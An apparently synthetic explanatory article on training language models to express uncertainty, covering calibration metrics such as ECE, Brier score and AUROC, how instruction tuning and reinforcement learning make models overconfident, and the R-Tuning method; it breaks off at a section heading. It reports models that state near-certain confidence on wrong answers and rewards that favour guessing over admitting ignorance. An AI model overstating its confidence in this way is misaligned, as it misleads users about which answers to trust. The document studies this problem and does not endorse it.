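# Training language models on uncertainty: effects on calibration and accuracy

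## What calibration and accuracy are, and what is claimed

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and writes by drawing on them. Systems built on these models answer questions in the same fluent tone whether or not they have learned the relevant fact, so a reader cannot tell a sound answer from a fabricated one by its tone. One remedy is to train the model on uncertainty, meaning how likely its answers are to be right, as well as on the answers themselves. Most researchers who have tried this report that the model's confidence becomes more trustworthy. Researchers disagree about the effect on accuracy, with some reporting more right answers, some the same number, and some fewer.

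### Accuracy, confidence, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Unless stated otherwise, it includes all questions, so a declined question counts as one the model did not get right. Confidence is the estimated probability that a particular answer is correct. The model may state it ("80% sure"), or a researcher may estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the answer, or from the share of repeated attempts that produce the same answer. Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

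The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes its standard from a 1982 paper by Dawid. The standard is that it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who announces "30%" every morning meets Dawid's standard perfectly, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says each morning that rain is either certain or impossible, and is right on 90% of days. This forecaster is miscalibrated, because one in ten of these certain forecasts is wrong, but is more useful. The second forecaster also has the better Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0.10 against 0.21, where lower is better). Foster and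 Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, argue for this reason against testing forecasters by calibration alone. A forecaster can always make the calibration error as small as he likes without the expertise to tell rainy days from dry ones.

Discrimination means sorting cases where an event happens from cases where it doesn't. In weather forecasting the event is "it will rain", while for a language model it is "this answer is right". The rival forecaster sorts wet days from dry ones very well, but the 90 right calls and the 10 wrong ones carry the same certainty, so a listener can't tell which calls to trust. A model that is right on 90% of questions and writes "100%" beside every answer has the same profile, with high accuracy, ten points of overconfidence (average confidence above the actual success rate) and no discrimination. Writing "90%" every time would make it perfectly calibrated, but its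 answers would be no better and the reader still wouldn't know which ones to check. Calibration can therefore improve through a shift in the overall level of confidence, with nothing learned about individual questions.

### How training produces a confident guesser

Developers build a chat or reasoning model in stages, and each stage affects confidence differently. Pretraining produces the base model by training a network to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The penalty at each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that followed. This penalty favours calibration. If the probabilities for some group of texts were systematically too high, scaling them down would lower the penalty, so further training should make that correction. Kalai and colleagues derive a weak form of calibration from this argument. They also reprint OpenAI's 2023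 histograms for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that calibration was worse after reinforcement learning. Calibration does not make a base model accurate. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has barely seen. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version of this work, reports that in an idealised setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the base model should invent at least 20% of birthdays.

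A base model continues text. Instruction tuning trains it to answer requests, using example requests with suitable answers. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, cite earlier work suggesting that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that instruction tuning mainly teaches format. But the example answers come from people who know things the model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues argue that training a model to give correct answers it had no means of knowing teaches it to guess, and that if no example contains "I don't know", it never learns to write that. Many developers also train the model on human preferences, which may have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

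Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are trained further with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, such as one in mathematics, several times. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and scores it 1 if they match and 0 if not. In the common version of the algorithm, training then makes attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. This can raise accuracy a great deal. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%.

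The confidence that the RLVR model wrote beside its answers was poorly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.37 between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score was also 0.37, and the written confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model that is right 63% of the time and writes "100%" every time would get exactly these scores. Reinforcement learning does not explain all of this, since the base model had a larger gap, 0.53, when Damani and colleagues prompted it for a number on the same questions. GPT-4's good calibration before reinforcement learning was in the probabilities it gave to the answer options, and nothing in pretraining guarantees that the confidence a model writes will be reliable too.

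A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else favors guessing over admitting ignorance. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores higher whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion post to the preprint, gives the example of a birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and an admission of ignorance has none. The reward also does not depend on stated confidence. A right answer scores 1 whether the model states 55% or 99% confidence, and a wrong answer scores 0 at any confidence, so this reward does not correct a model that always claims certainty.

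The same arithmetic applies to the tests developers use to compare finished models. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues added rules of this kind, in the equivalent form of partial credit for abstaining, to the 4,326 short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA, and gave them to four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but Kalai and colleagues report that at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is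 worse than declining every question. The result predates the newer models that have since replaced these four.

### What "learning uncertainty" can mean

"Training on uncertainty" covers quite different interventions. The simplest adds words to the training examples. Zhang and colleagues append "I am sure" to examples the model answered correctly before tuning, and "I am unsure" to the rest.

A finer-grained approach trains the model towards a specific level of confidence. If it solves a problem in three attempts out of eight, training can push its stated confidence towards 38%. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use the success rate over a group of attempts in this way, together with the outcome of each individual attempt. Damani and colleagues set no such target. Their model learns what confidence to state by trial and error, using a reward that is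 higher for a right answer and lower the further the stated confidence is from the outcome.

Softening the target probabilities trains a model without requiring it to state its confidence. In ordinary training on a multiple-choice question, the target is 100% for the right option and 0% for every other, so training keeps pushing the model towards certainty even when it already picks the right option. Label smoothing, an older technique, lowers the target for the right option to 90%, for example, and divides the remainder among the other options. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary target but also trains the model towards the probabilities it gave early in training, when its predictions on hard cases were still uncertain.

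Training with labels, numbers or rewards changes what the model writes. Softened targets change only the probabilities that researchers use to measure its confidence. Xie and colleagues test softened targets on image classification and multiple-choice questions, where there is a short, fixed list of possible answers. Until someone tests both written confidence and confidence measured from probabilities, success with one is weak evidence about the other.

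### Three claims and four views

A report that training on uncertainty "improves" a model may mean that its confidence is better calibrated, that it answers a larger share of all questions correctly, or that a larger share of the answers it chooses to give are correct. One of these can improve without the others, as results that OpenAI published for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA show. The last row is calculated from the others by division.

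| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |

Over all questions, o4-mini is slightly more accurate. Among the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini is right nearly twice as often. Neither figure measures calibration, because the table contains no stated probabilities. The two models also differ in much more than how often they decline to answer, so the comparison shows how the claims differ but doesn't test the effect of any kind of training.

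Kalai and colleagues kept four models fixed and had each one answer SimpleQA questions twice, check whether its two answers agreed, and decline if they did not. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, because the check discards some correct answers too. Accuracy among the answers given can therefore diverge from accuracy over all questions. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 questions right and then learn to decline 30 of them, 25 of which it would have got wrong. Its accuracy among the answers given would rise from 60% to 79% without any gain in knowledge, while its accuracy over all questions would fall to 55%.

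Published comparisons sometimes mix these figures. In their main accuracy results, Zhang and colleagues score the R-Tuning model only on the questions it chose to answer, but score the conventionally tuned model on every question. They also make the stronger claim that learning uncertainty improved the accuracy of the answers themselves, a finding they call unexpected. This claim needs the most explanation, because it is less obvious why learning to write "I am unsure" should give a model more right answers than why training should improve the other measures. Practice at stating confidence should improve the stated confidence, and a model that declines the questions it does worst on will be more accurate on the rest even if none of its answers change.

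Each group whose training method is described above reports that the method improves calibration. The groups disagree about how such training affects the answers and about when in training to intervene. Zhang and colleagues hold that learning uncertainty improves the answers. Damani and colleagues hold that a single reward can train answers and confidence together without making either worse. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict as goals once a model is overconfident, so training should handle them separately. Xie and colleagues find that models are best calibrated early in training or fine-tuning, and conclude that training should preserve the uncertainty a model already has.

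## How calibration is measured in instruction-tuned models

The four groups obtain confidence in different ways and report different scores, so readers can't compare their numbers directly. Any calibration score depends on whether each answer was right and how confident the model was in it. Multiple-choice, short-answer and mathematics tests already show whether an answer was right. Confidence is harder to measure because there are several signals of it in a language model and they can disagree, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

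### Ways of obtaining confidence

Early studies measured confidence using the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the point where the answer begins and take the highest as the model's confidence. This takes one pass through the model and no extra text, but it requires access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold for commercial models.

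Longer answers are harder to score. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a one-token answer with a token probability of 0.95 scores 0.95, but a ten-token answer with the same probability for each token scores about 0.60. Researchers often correct for length by taking the *T*-th root for an answer of *T* tokens, which gives 0.95 in both cases. Neither the original probability nor the corrected one separates uncertainty about the facts from variation in wording. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models asked for the capital of France. One model's answers vary between several cities, while the other's all name Paris in different wordings, yet a measure based on token probabilities can give similar values for both.

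In chat models, these probabilities also cluster near 1.0. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GPT-4o did on 22.7%. Because these answers all have the same confidence, no cut-off can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

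Calibration is also harder to measure when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", the model then gives the letter B a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning is sound. That probability measures how well the letter follows from the reasoning and does not account for the possibility that a second attempt would have ended in C.

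Sampling agreement estimates a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times. If six of ten attempts end in B, the confidence in B is 60%. With free-form answers, researchers must first group the samples by meaning. In the procedure Nikitin and colleagues describe, a second model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. The share of samples in each group can then serve as the confidence in that answer. Researchers can also combine the shares into semantic entropy, which is −Σ *p* log *p* over the groups and equals zero when every sample means the same thing. Entropy can be used to rank questions by certainty, but it isn't a probability of being right, so researchers must convert it to one before they can check its calibration.

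Generating ten samples to estimate confidence takes ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and the number of comparisons between samples grows with the square of the number of samples. Ten samples also allow confidence to be measured only in steps of ten percentage points. More seriously, a model that repeats the same mistake in every sample gets full confidence for a wrong answer.

Verbalised confidence is much easier to obtain, because the model writes a number beside its answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explain in the prompt that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. The method works on any model that follows instructions and produces the figure that users see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the number is sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt. The number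 also mixes two abilities, since a model may have usable information about its own uncertainty but express it badly.

A fourth method has the model judge an answer that has already been given. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this by showing the model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is true, and measuring the probability of the token "True". This probability is usually called P(True), and R-Tuning uses the probability of "sure" in a similar way. The method requires one more short question per answer and, again, access to token probabilities. A model that has learned something false will tend to rate it as true, and the result also depends on how the researcher presents the answer.

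Finally, a researcher can train a separate classifier to predict whether an answer is right, based on the question and answer or on the model's internal activations. Training it requires a large set of the model's answers already marked right or wrong, and the classifier may fail on questions unlike those in the set. This method also measures the calibration of the classifier rather than that of the language model, which may still state 100% confidence in every answer.

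### Scores and a worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, and 42 of them are right. It gives the other 40 at 50% confidence, and 20 of them are right. Its accuracy is 0.62.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common score. The researcher sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

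ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If 60% of a model's answers fall in the 90% confidence bin and 40% in the 50% bin, and the accuracies of those bins are 0.70 and 0.50, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

The Brier score needs no bins. With *p* for the confidence, *y* for the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and *N* for the number of answers, it is:

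Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Each of the 42 right answers at 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01, each of the 18 wrong answers at 90% has 0.81, and each of the 40 answers at 50% has 0.25, whether right or wrong. These errors add up to 25 over 100 answers, so the Brier score is 0.25.

This score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best on average by stating the true probability. If answers of some kind are right with probability *q* and the model states *p*, the expected cost is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on what the model states, and it vanishes when *p* equals *q*. Averaging the two terms over all the answers splits the Brier score in two:

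Brier = Σ share × (confidence − accuracy)² + Σ share × accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Each sum runs over the groups of answers with the same stated confidence. The first sum is the calibration part, 0.6 × 0.20² = 0.024 in the example. The second is the refinement part, 0.6 × 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.226. Refinement is what would remain if the model corrected every confidence level to match its success rate. It is low when the model's groups are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. (The split is exact only if all the answers in a group share one confidence value. With wide bins a small remainder is left over.)

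AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(right answer higher) + ½ P(tie)

The example has 62 × 38 = 2,356 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 840 of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 50%. Another 1,156 pairs are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (840 + 578) ÷ 2,356, or about 0.60.

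Average precision (AP), the score that Zhang and colleagues report for R-Tuning, accepts answers from the most to the least confident. At each step *k* it records the precision *P*(*k*), which is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the recall *R*(*k*), which is the share of all right answers accepted so far:

AP = Σ (*R*(*k*) − *R*(*k* − 1)) × *P*(*k*)

Accepting only the 90% group captures 42 of the 62 right answers at a precision of 0.70. Accepting everything adds the other 20 right answers and lowers precision to 0.62. AP is therefore about 0.67.

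Two simple changes to the stated confidence show how differently these scores behave. In both, all 100 answers stay exactly the same.

| | As stated | "90%" becomes "70%" | "62%" beside every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ECE | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.226 | 0.236 |
| of which calibration | 0.024 | 0 | 0 |
| of which refinement | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.236 |
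| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| AP | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Relabelling 90% confidence as 70% brings ECE to zero and leaves AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. Assigning 62% to every answer also brings ECE to zero, but it removes all discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. The resulting Brier score is only 0.010 worse than after relabelling, because most of the score depends on how often the model is wrong.

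### How the scores can mislead

ECE depends on the width of the bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 62% confidence and gets 36 right, then gives 50 at 68% and gets 29 right. It is underconfident by ten points in the first group and overconfident by ten in the second. In a single bin from 60% to 70% these errors cancel and ECE is zero, but with bins five points wide it is 0.10. Bins with very few answers inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that states 70% confidence on ten answers will usually not get exactly seven right, and in bins of that size chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11 between confidence and accuracy.

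Some researchers therefore choose the bins so that each holds the same number of answers, which can change the result substantially. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) reports a calibration error for Dolly-12B, an early instruction-tuned model, of 0.56 with equal-width bins and 0.31 with equal-count bins, on identical predictions. Scale AI's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, instead uses a root-mean-square error computed from stated confidence. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so on the same bins this error is never below ECE and is usually above it.

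ECE can also fall because accuracy rises. If a model writes "90%" beside every answer, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.15 when its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, even though it has learned nothing about its own uncertainty. The Brier score and AP have the same weakness. AP equals accuracy when a model's confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so a training method that raises AP may have improved the confidence or only the answers. AUROC is less affected by accuracy, but it can still change, because a model with different accuracy makes different mistakes, and the remaining ones may be easier or harder to spot.

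ECE is always at least the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, because a weighted average of absolute gaps can't be smaller than the absolute value of the average gap. The two are equal when no bin errs in the opposite direction from the others. In the example above, mean confidence is 0.74 and accuracy is 0.62, and the difference of 0.12 accounts for all of the ECE. Much of a reported improvement in ECE may therefore come from a general lowering of confidence. Readers can check this when a study reports mean confidence and accuracy, which most studies could easily do.

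Measured calibration depends as much on how confidence is obtained as on the model. In one comparison on TriviaQA, *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.32 for answer probabilities, 0.37 for written percentages and 0.13 for APRICOT, a separately trained calibrator. However, APRICOT was worse than answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.71. If a study measures confidence one way before training and another way afterwards, the change in method may account for some of the difference in calibration.

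### What instruction tuning does to calibration

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) most carefully separates the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's. Earlier studies changed both at once by comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned model in its chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used six open models available in both versions, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They gave them MMLU questions in three set-ups: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters and calculated ECE with ten bins of equal width.

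| Average of six models | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| ECE | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Brier score | 0.153 | 0.217 | 0.232 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 3.7% and ECE by 13.1%, with the template adding another 2.74%. The averages show that these are percentage points. ECE more than tripled, and most of the rise came from the tuning itself. The Brier score worsened even though accuracy improved, so the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

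Individual models vary widely around these averages. With both tuning and the template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in the larger Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smaller Gemma model. The Gemma result also casts doubt on the scoring. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options. But this model answered 58.1% of questions correctly and has a Brier score of 0.416. At that accuracy, a Brier score averaged over four options can't exceed about 0.35, whereas scoring only the chosen option gives 0.42 for a model that is always certain. The published figures therefore probably describe the chosen answer alone, which is also what most other studies measure.

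Instruction tuning still worsened calibration when models were asked directly for their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model judge all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers it judged were wrong, which makes overconfidence weigh heavily in the ECE. Average ECE rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the tuned models with P(True), and from 0.39 to 0.61 with written percentages. A study that used P(True) for the base models and written percentages for the tuned ones would report a rise of 0.51, but 0.30 of that would come from the difference between the two methods, which was present before tuning.

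The chat template also affected these judgements. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written them, or in the user's turn. Confidence was higher in the assistant's turn by 16 points with P(True), 18 points with written percentages and 27 points with verbal labels from "very low" to "very high". They call this ownership bias and also found it in GPT-5.2, where the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Position may not explain the whole effect, because one prompt said "your answer" and the other "the answer". Confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% in the user's turn.

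Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the average ECE for P(True) from 0.29 to 0.19 without retraining. A training method presented as improving verbalised confidence or self-judgement ought to beat this prompt change, which takes almost no effort.

Other studies of answer probabilities also find that calibration worsens after instruction tuning. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compares seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models with their base versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. ECE rose in all seven, from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. Accuracy improved in three models and declined in four, never by more than about three points, so the change in accuracy can't account for the rise. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues asked models to classify causal claims in medical abstracts, and nearly all of them performed at about chance. The base model Pythia-12B was right on 23%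 of the sentences and had an ECE of 0.15, while Dolly-12B, its instruction-tuned version, was right on 21% and had an ECE of 0.56. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that open models became overconfident after instruction tuning, whichever dataset their developers had used.

Instruction tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Of eight pairs of base and tuned models, five were worse calibrated after tuning and three were better. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066 on this task but rose from 0.06 to 0.45 on MMLU-Pro, so the effect of instruction tuning on calibration isn't a fixed property of the model. The reversal could be due to the different task or to the intent study's measure of confidence in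 free text, which the study describes as approximate.

*On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) argues more broadly that calibration should concern only what matters for the task. A tuned model may phrase its answers differently from a base model, for instance at greater length, and this alone can affect a token-based measure. Instead, the model answers a question ten times, and a judge, GPT-4o Mini, rates how far the answers agree in substance. The average agreement is the expected score if the model is well calibrated. The judge then compares the model's answer with the reference to get the actual score. A generalised ECE measures the gap between expected and actual scores, and it reduces to the ordinary ECE when the only possible ratings are "same" and "different".

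Wang and Holmes applied this measure to Llama-3.1-70B before and after instruction tuning, with 1,000 questions from each of several datasets. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) had found that token-level ECE rose by 0.1 to 0.2 on three question sets. By the new measure, calibration worsened much less, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Selective answering, in which the model declines the questions it is least certain about, worked about as well after tuning as before, or better. Wang and Holmes conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the harm to calibration.

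However, their comparison changes the model as well as the measure, because Tian and colleagues worked before Llama 3.1 existed. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested models using ordinary token probabilities, the larger Llama 3.1 model's calibration suffered least. Tuning raised its ECE by only 0.02, or 0.05 with the template included. The mild damage that Wang and Holmes observed may therefore be due more to the model than to measuring by meaning.

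In other models, instruction tuning still harms calibration when confidence is measured by meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers repeatedly, had a strong language model reduce each one to its core, and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. They tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, asking for a single word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but step-by-step reasoning worsened their calibration. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any of the three styles. Agreement between samples therefore does not guarantee good calibration in a reasoning model, even though it avoids the problem of measuring answer-token probabilities after the reasoning has already settled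 the answer.

For models that are already tuned, sampling may still be the best choice. Wang and Holmes compared it with P(True) and verbalised confidence on instruction-tuned models and found that it generally gave the lowest calibration error, except again on TruthfulQA. Only the sampling method benefited from the judge's ratings, as they acknowledge, so the comparison wasn't quite even.

### Measurements on recent frontier models

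These before-and-after comparisons all use open models, because outsiders rarely have access to the base version of a commercial one. Developers could publish such comparisons themselves but mostly don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The exception they name is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which includes calibration histograms from before and after reinforcement learning. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found GPT-4 much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, against 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reported markedly lower calibration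 errors on Humanity's Last Exam for those two reasoning models than for earlier ones. Newer models can evidently be better calibrated than older ones, regardless of how tuning affects calibration within a generation.

ConfidenceBench gives the widest recent comparison of finished models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. They asked 15 models each question three times and recorded the written confidence. A model that guesses at random and writes "25%" gets a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 had worse (higher) scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. Gemini was more accurate, with 82.7% of questions right against Claude's 76.0%,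 but Claude had the lower ECE, 0.069 against 0.086. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model of the same generation, had a Brier score of 0.367 and an ECE of 0.344.

A single human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, reached a Brier score of 0.105 and the lowest ECE of all, 0.053, but one person is a weak baseline. The benchmark also scores a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. Such answers are well calibrated by construction, which lowers the ECE of models that often refuse. The smallest GPT-5 model refused on 18.7% of questions.

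Results on harder tasks are less reassuring. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds no well-calibrated model on its proof tasks, though GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came closest, with calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13. At the highest of five confidence levels, GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point and Gemini 3.1 by 12. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. In one of the two test conditions, 123 answers in that range had a mean confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%. Because the confidence scores vary so little, they give users little help in identifying the 17% of answers that are wrong.

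The largest recent gap between stated confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each before trying. They removed eight problems that were already solved, two by the model while it compiled the list, and five with faulty or unclear statements, which left 87. The mean stated probability was 0.617, but the model settled only nine problems, or 10.3%. ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between the mean stated probability and the success rate, because the model was overconfident in every confidence band. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. Under the decomposition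 given above, calibration accounts for about 0.27 of the Brier score and refinement for 0.08.

The model's probabilities were better at ranking the problems than at predicting how often it would succeed. AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, against five of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes and some of the problems shared a method of proof. The model gave its probabilities before attempting the problems, which is a different task from judging a finished answer. Because the model chose the problems and kept only those it rated above 50%, the results don't cover problems it would have rated lower.

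## The case that learning uncertainty improves the answers: R-Tuning

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model which learns how certain it is about its training questions also answers more test questions correctly than a model that learns the answers alone. Most researchers who train a model on uncertainty want better confidence and only hope that the answers don't get worse. The work on R-Tuning appeared as a preprint in 2023 and was published in 2024 at NAACL, a leading conference on language processing. Zhang and colleagues tested three open base models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters (OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B). Newer models surpassed all three long ago, so the results are some evidence about the training method but very little about what current systems can do.

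### The training procedure

R-Tuning is a small change to ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on questions with their correct answers. Before training, the base model answers every question in the training set once. A program checks these answers against the answer key and splits the questions into a "certain" set, which the model got right, and an "uncertain" set, which it got wrong. In both sets, each training example contains the question, its correct answer, and a fixed question asking whether the model is sure of its answer. The example ends with "I am sure" in the certain set or "I am unsure" in the uncertain set. The base model then trains on all the examples together, in a single pass.

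One dataset, ParaRel, contains short factual questions, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. If the base model answers "Bulgaria", the training example ends with "I am sure". If it answers "Romania", the training example still gives "Bulgaria" as the answer but ends with "I am unsure".

The training loss is the negative log probability used in pretraining, averaged over the tokens of the answer and of the uncertainty expression. Where the model predicts "sure" or "unsure", this loss is a proper scoring rule. If a share *q* of similar examples end in "sure" and the model gives that word probability *p*, its expected loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The model should therefore learn how often the base model gets questions of that kind right, which is different from how often the tuned model does. On ParaRel questions of the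 kinds used in training, LLaMA-7B was right 37.79% of the time before fine-tuning and 63.72% after ordinary fine-tuning.

In R-Tuning's training examples, "I am sure" and "I am unsure" always follow a correct answer, so no example pairs a wrong answer with "I am unsure". The model can learn which questions are hard, but the examples don't train it to recognize when a particular answer is wrong.

Lucky guesses also affect the labels. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and the questions it gets right go into the certain set. Before tuning, OpenLLaMA-3B scored 21.22% on the in-domain part of MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its certain set for that task was probably close to a random sample of the questions.

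After the tuned model answers a new question, it is asked the same question about whether it is sure, and it assigns a probability to the word "sure". Zhang and colleagues describe the model's confidence as a weighted combination of this probability and the probability of the answer, but they do not give the weights.

The R-Tuning paper also tests a variant, R-Tuning-R, that replaces the correct answer with an expression of ignorance whenever the base model got the question wrong. This removes many answers the model could have learned. On in-domain ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B trained this way answered 44.65% of the questions and got 82.79% of those right. It therefore answered only 37% of all questions correctly, compared with 60.58% after ordinary fine-tuning. Standard R-Tuning keeps every answer, so it is a fairer test of whether learning uncertainty improves the answers.

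### Splitting the questions by entropy

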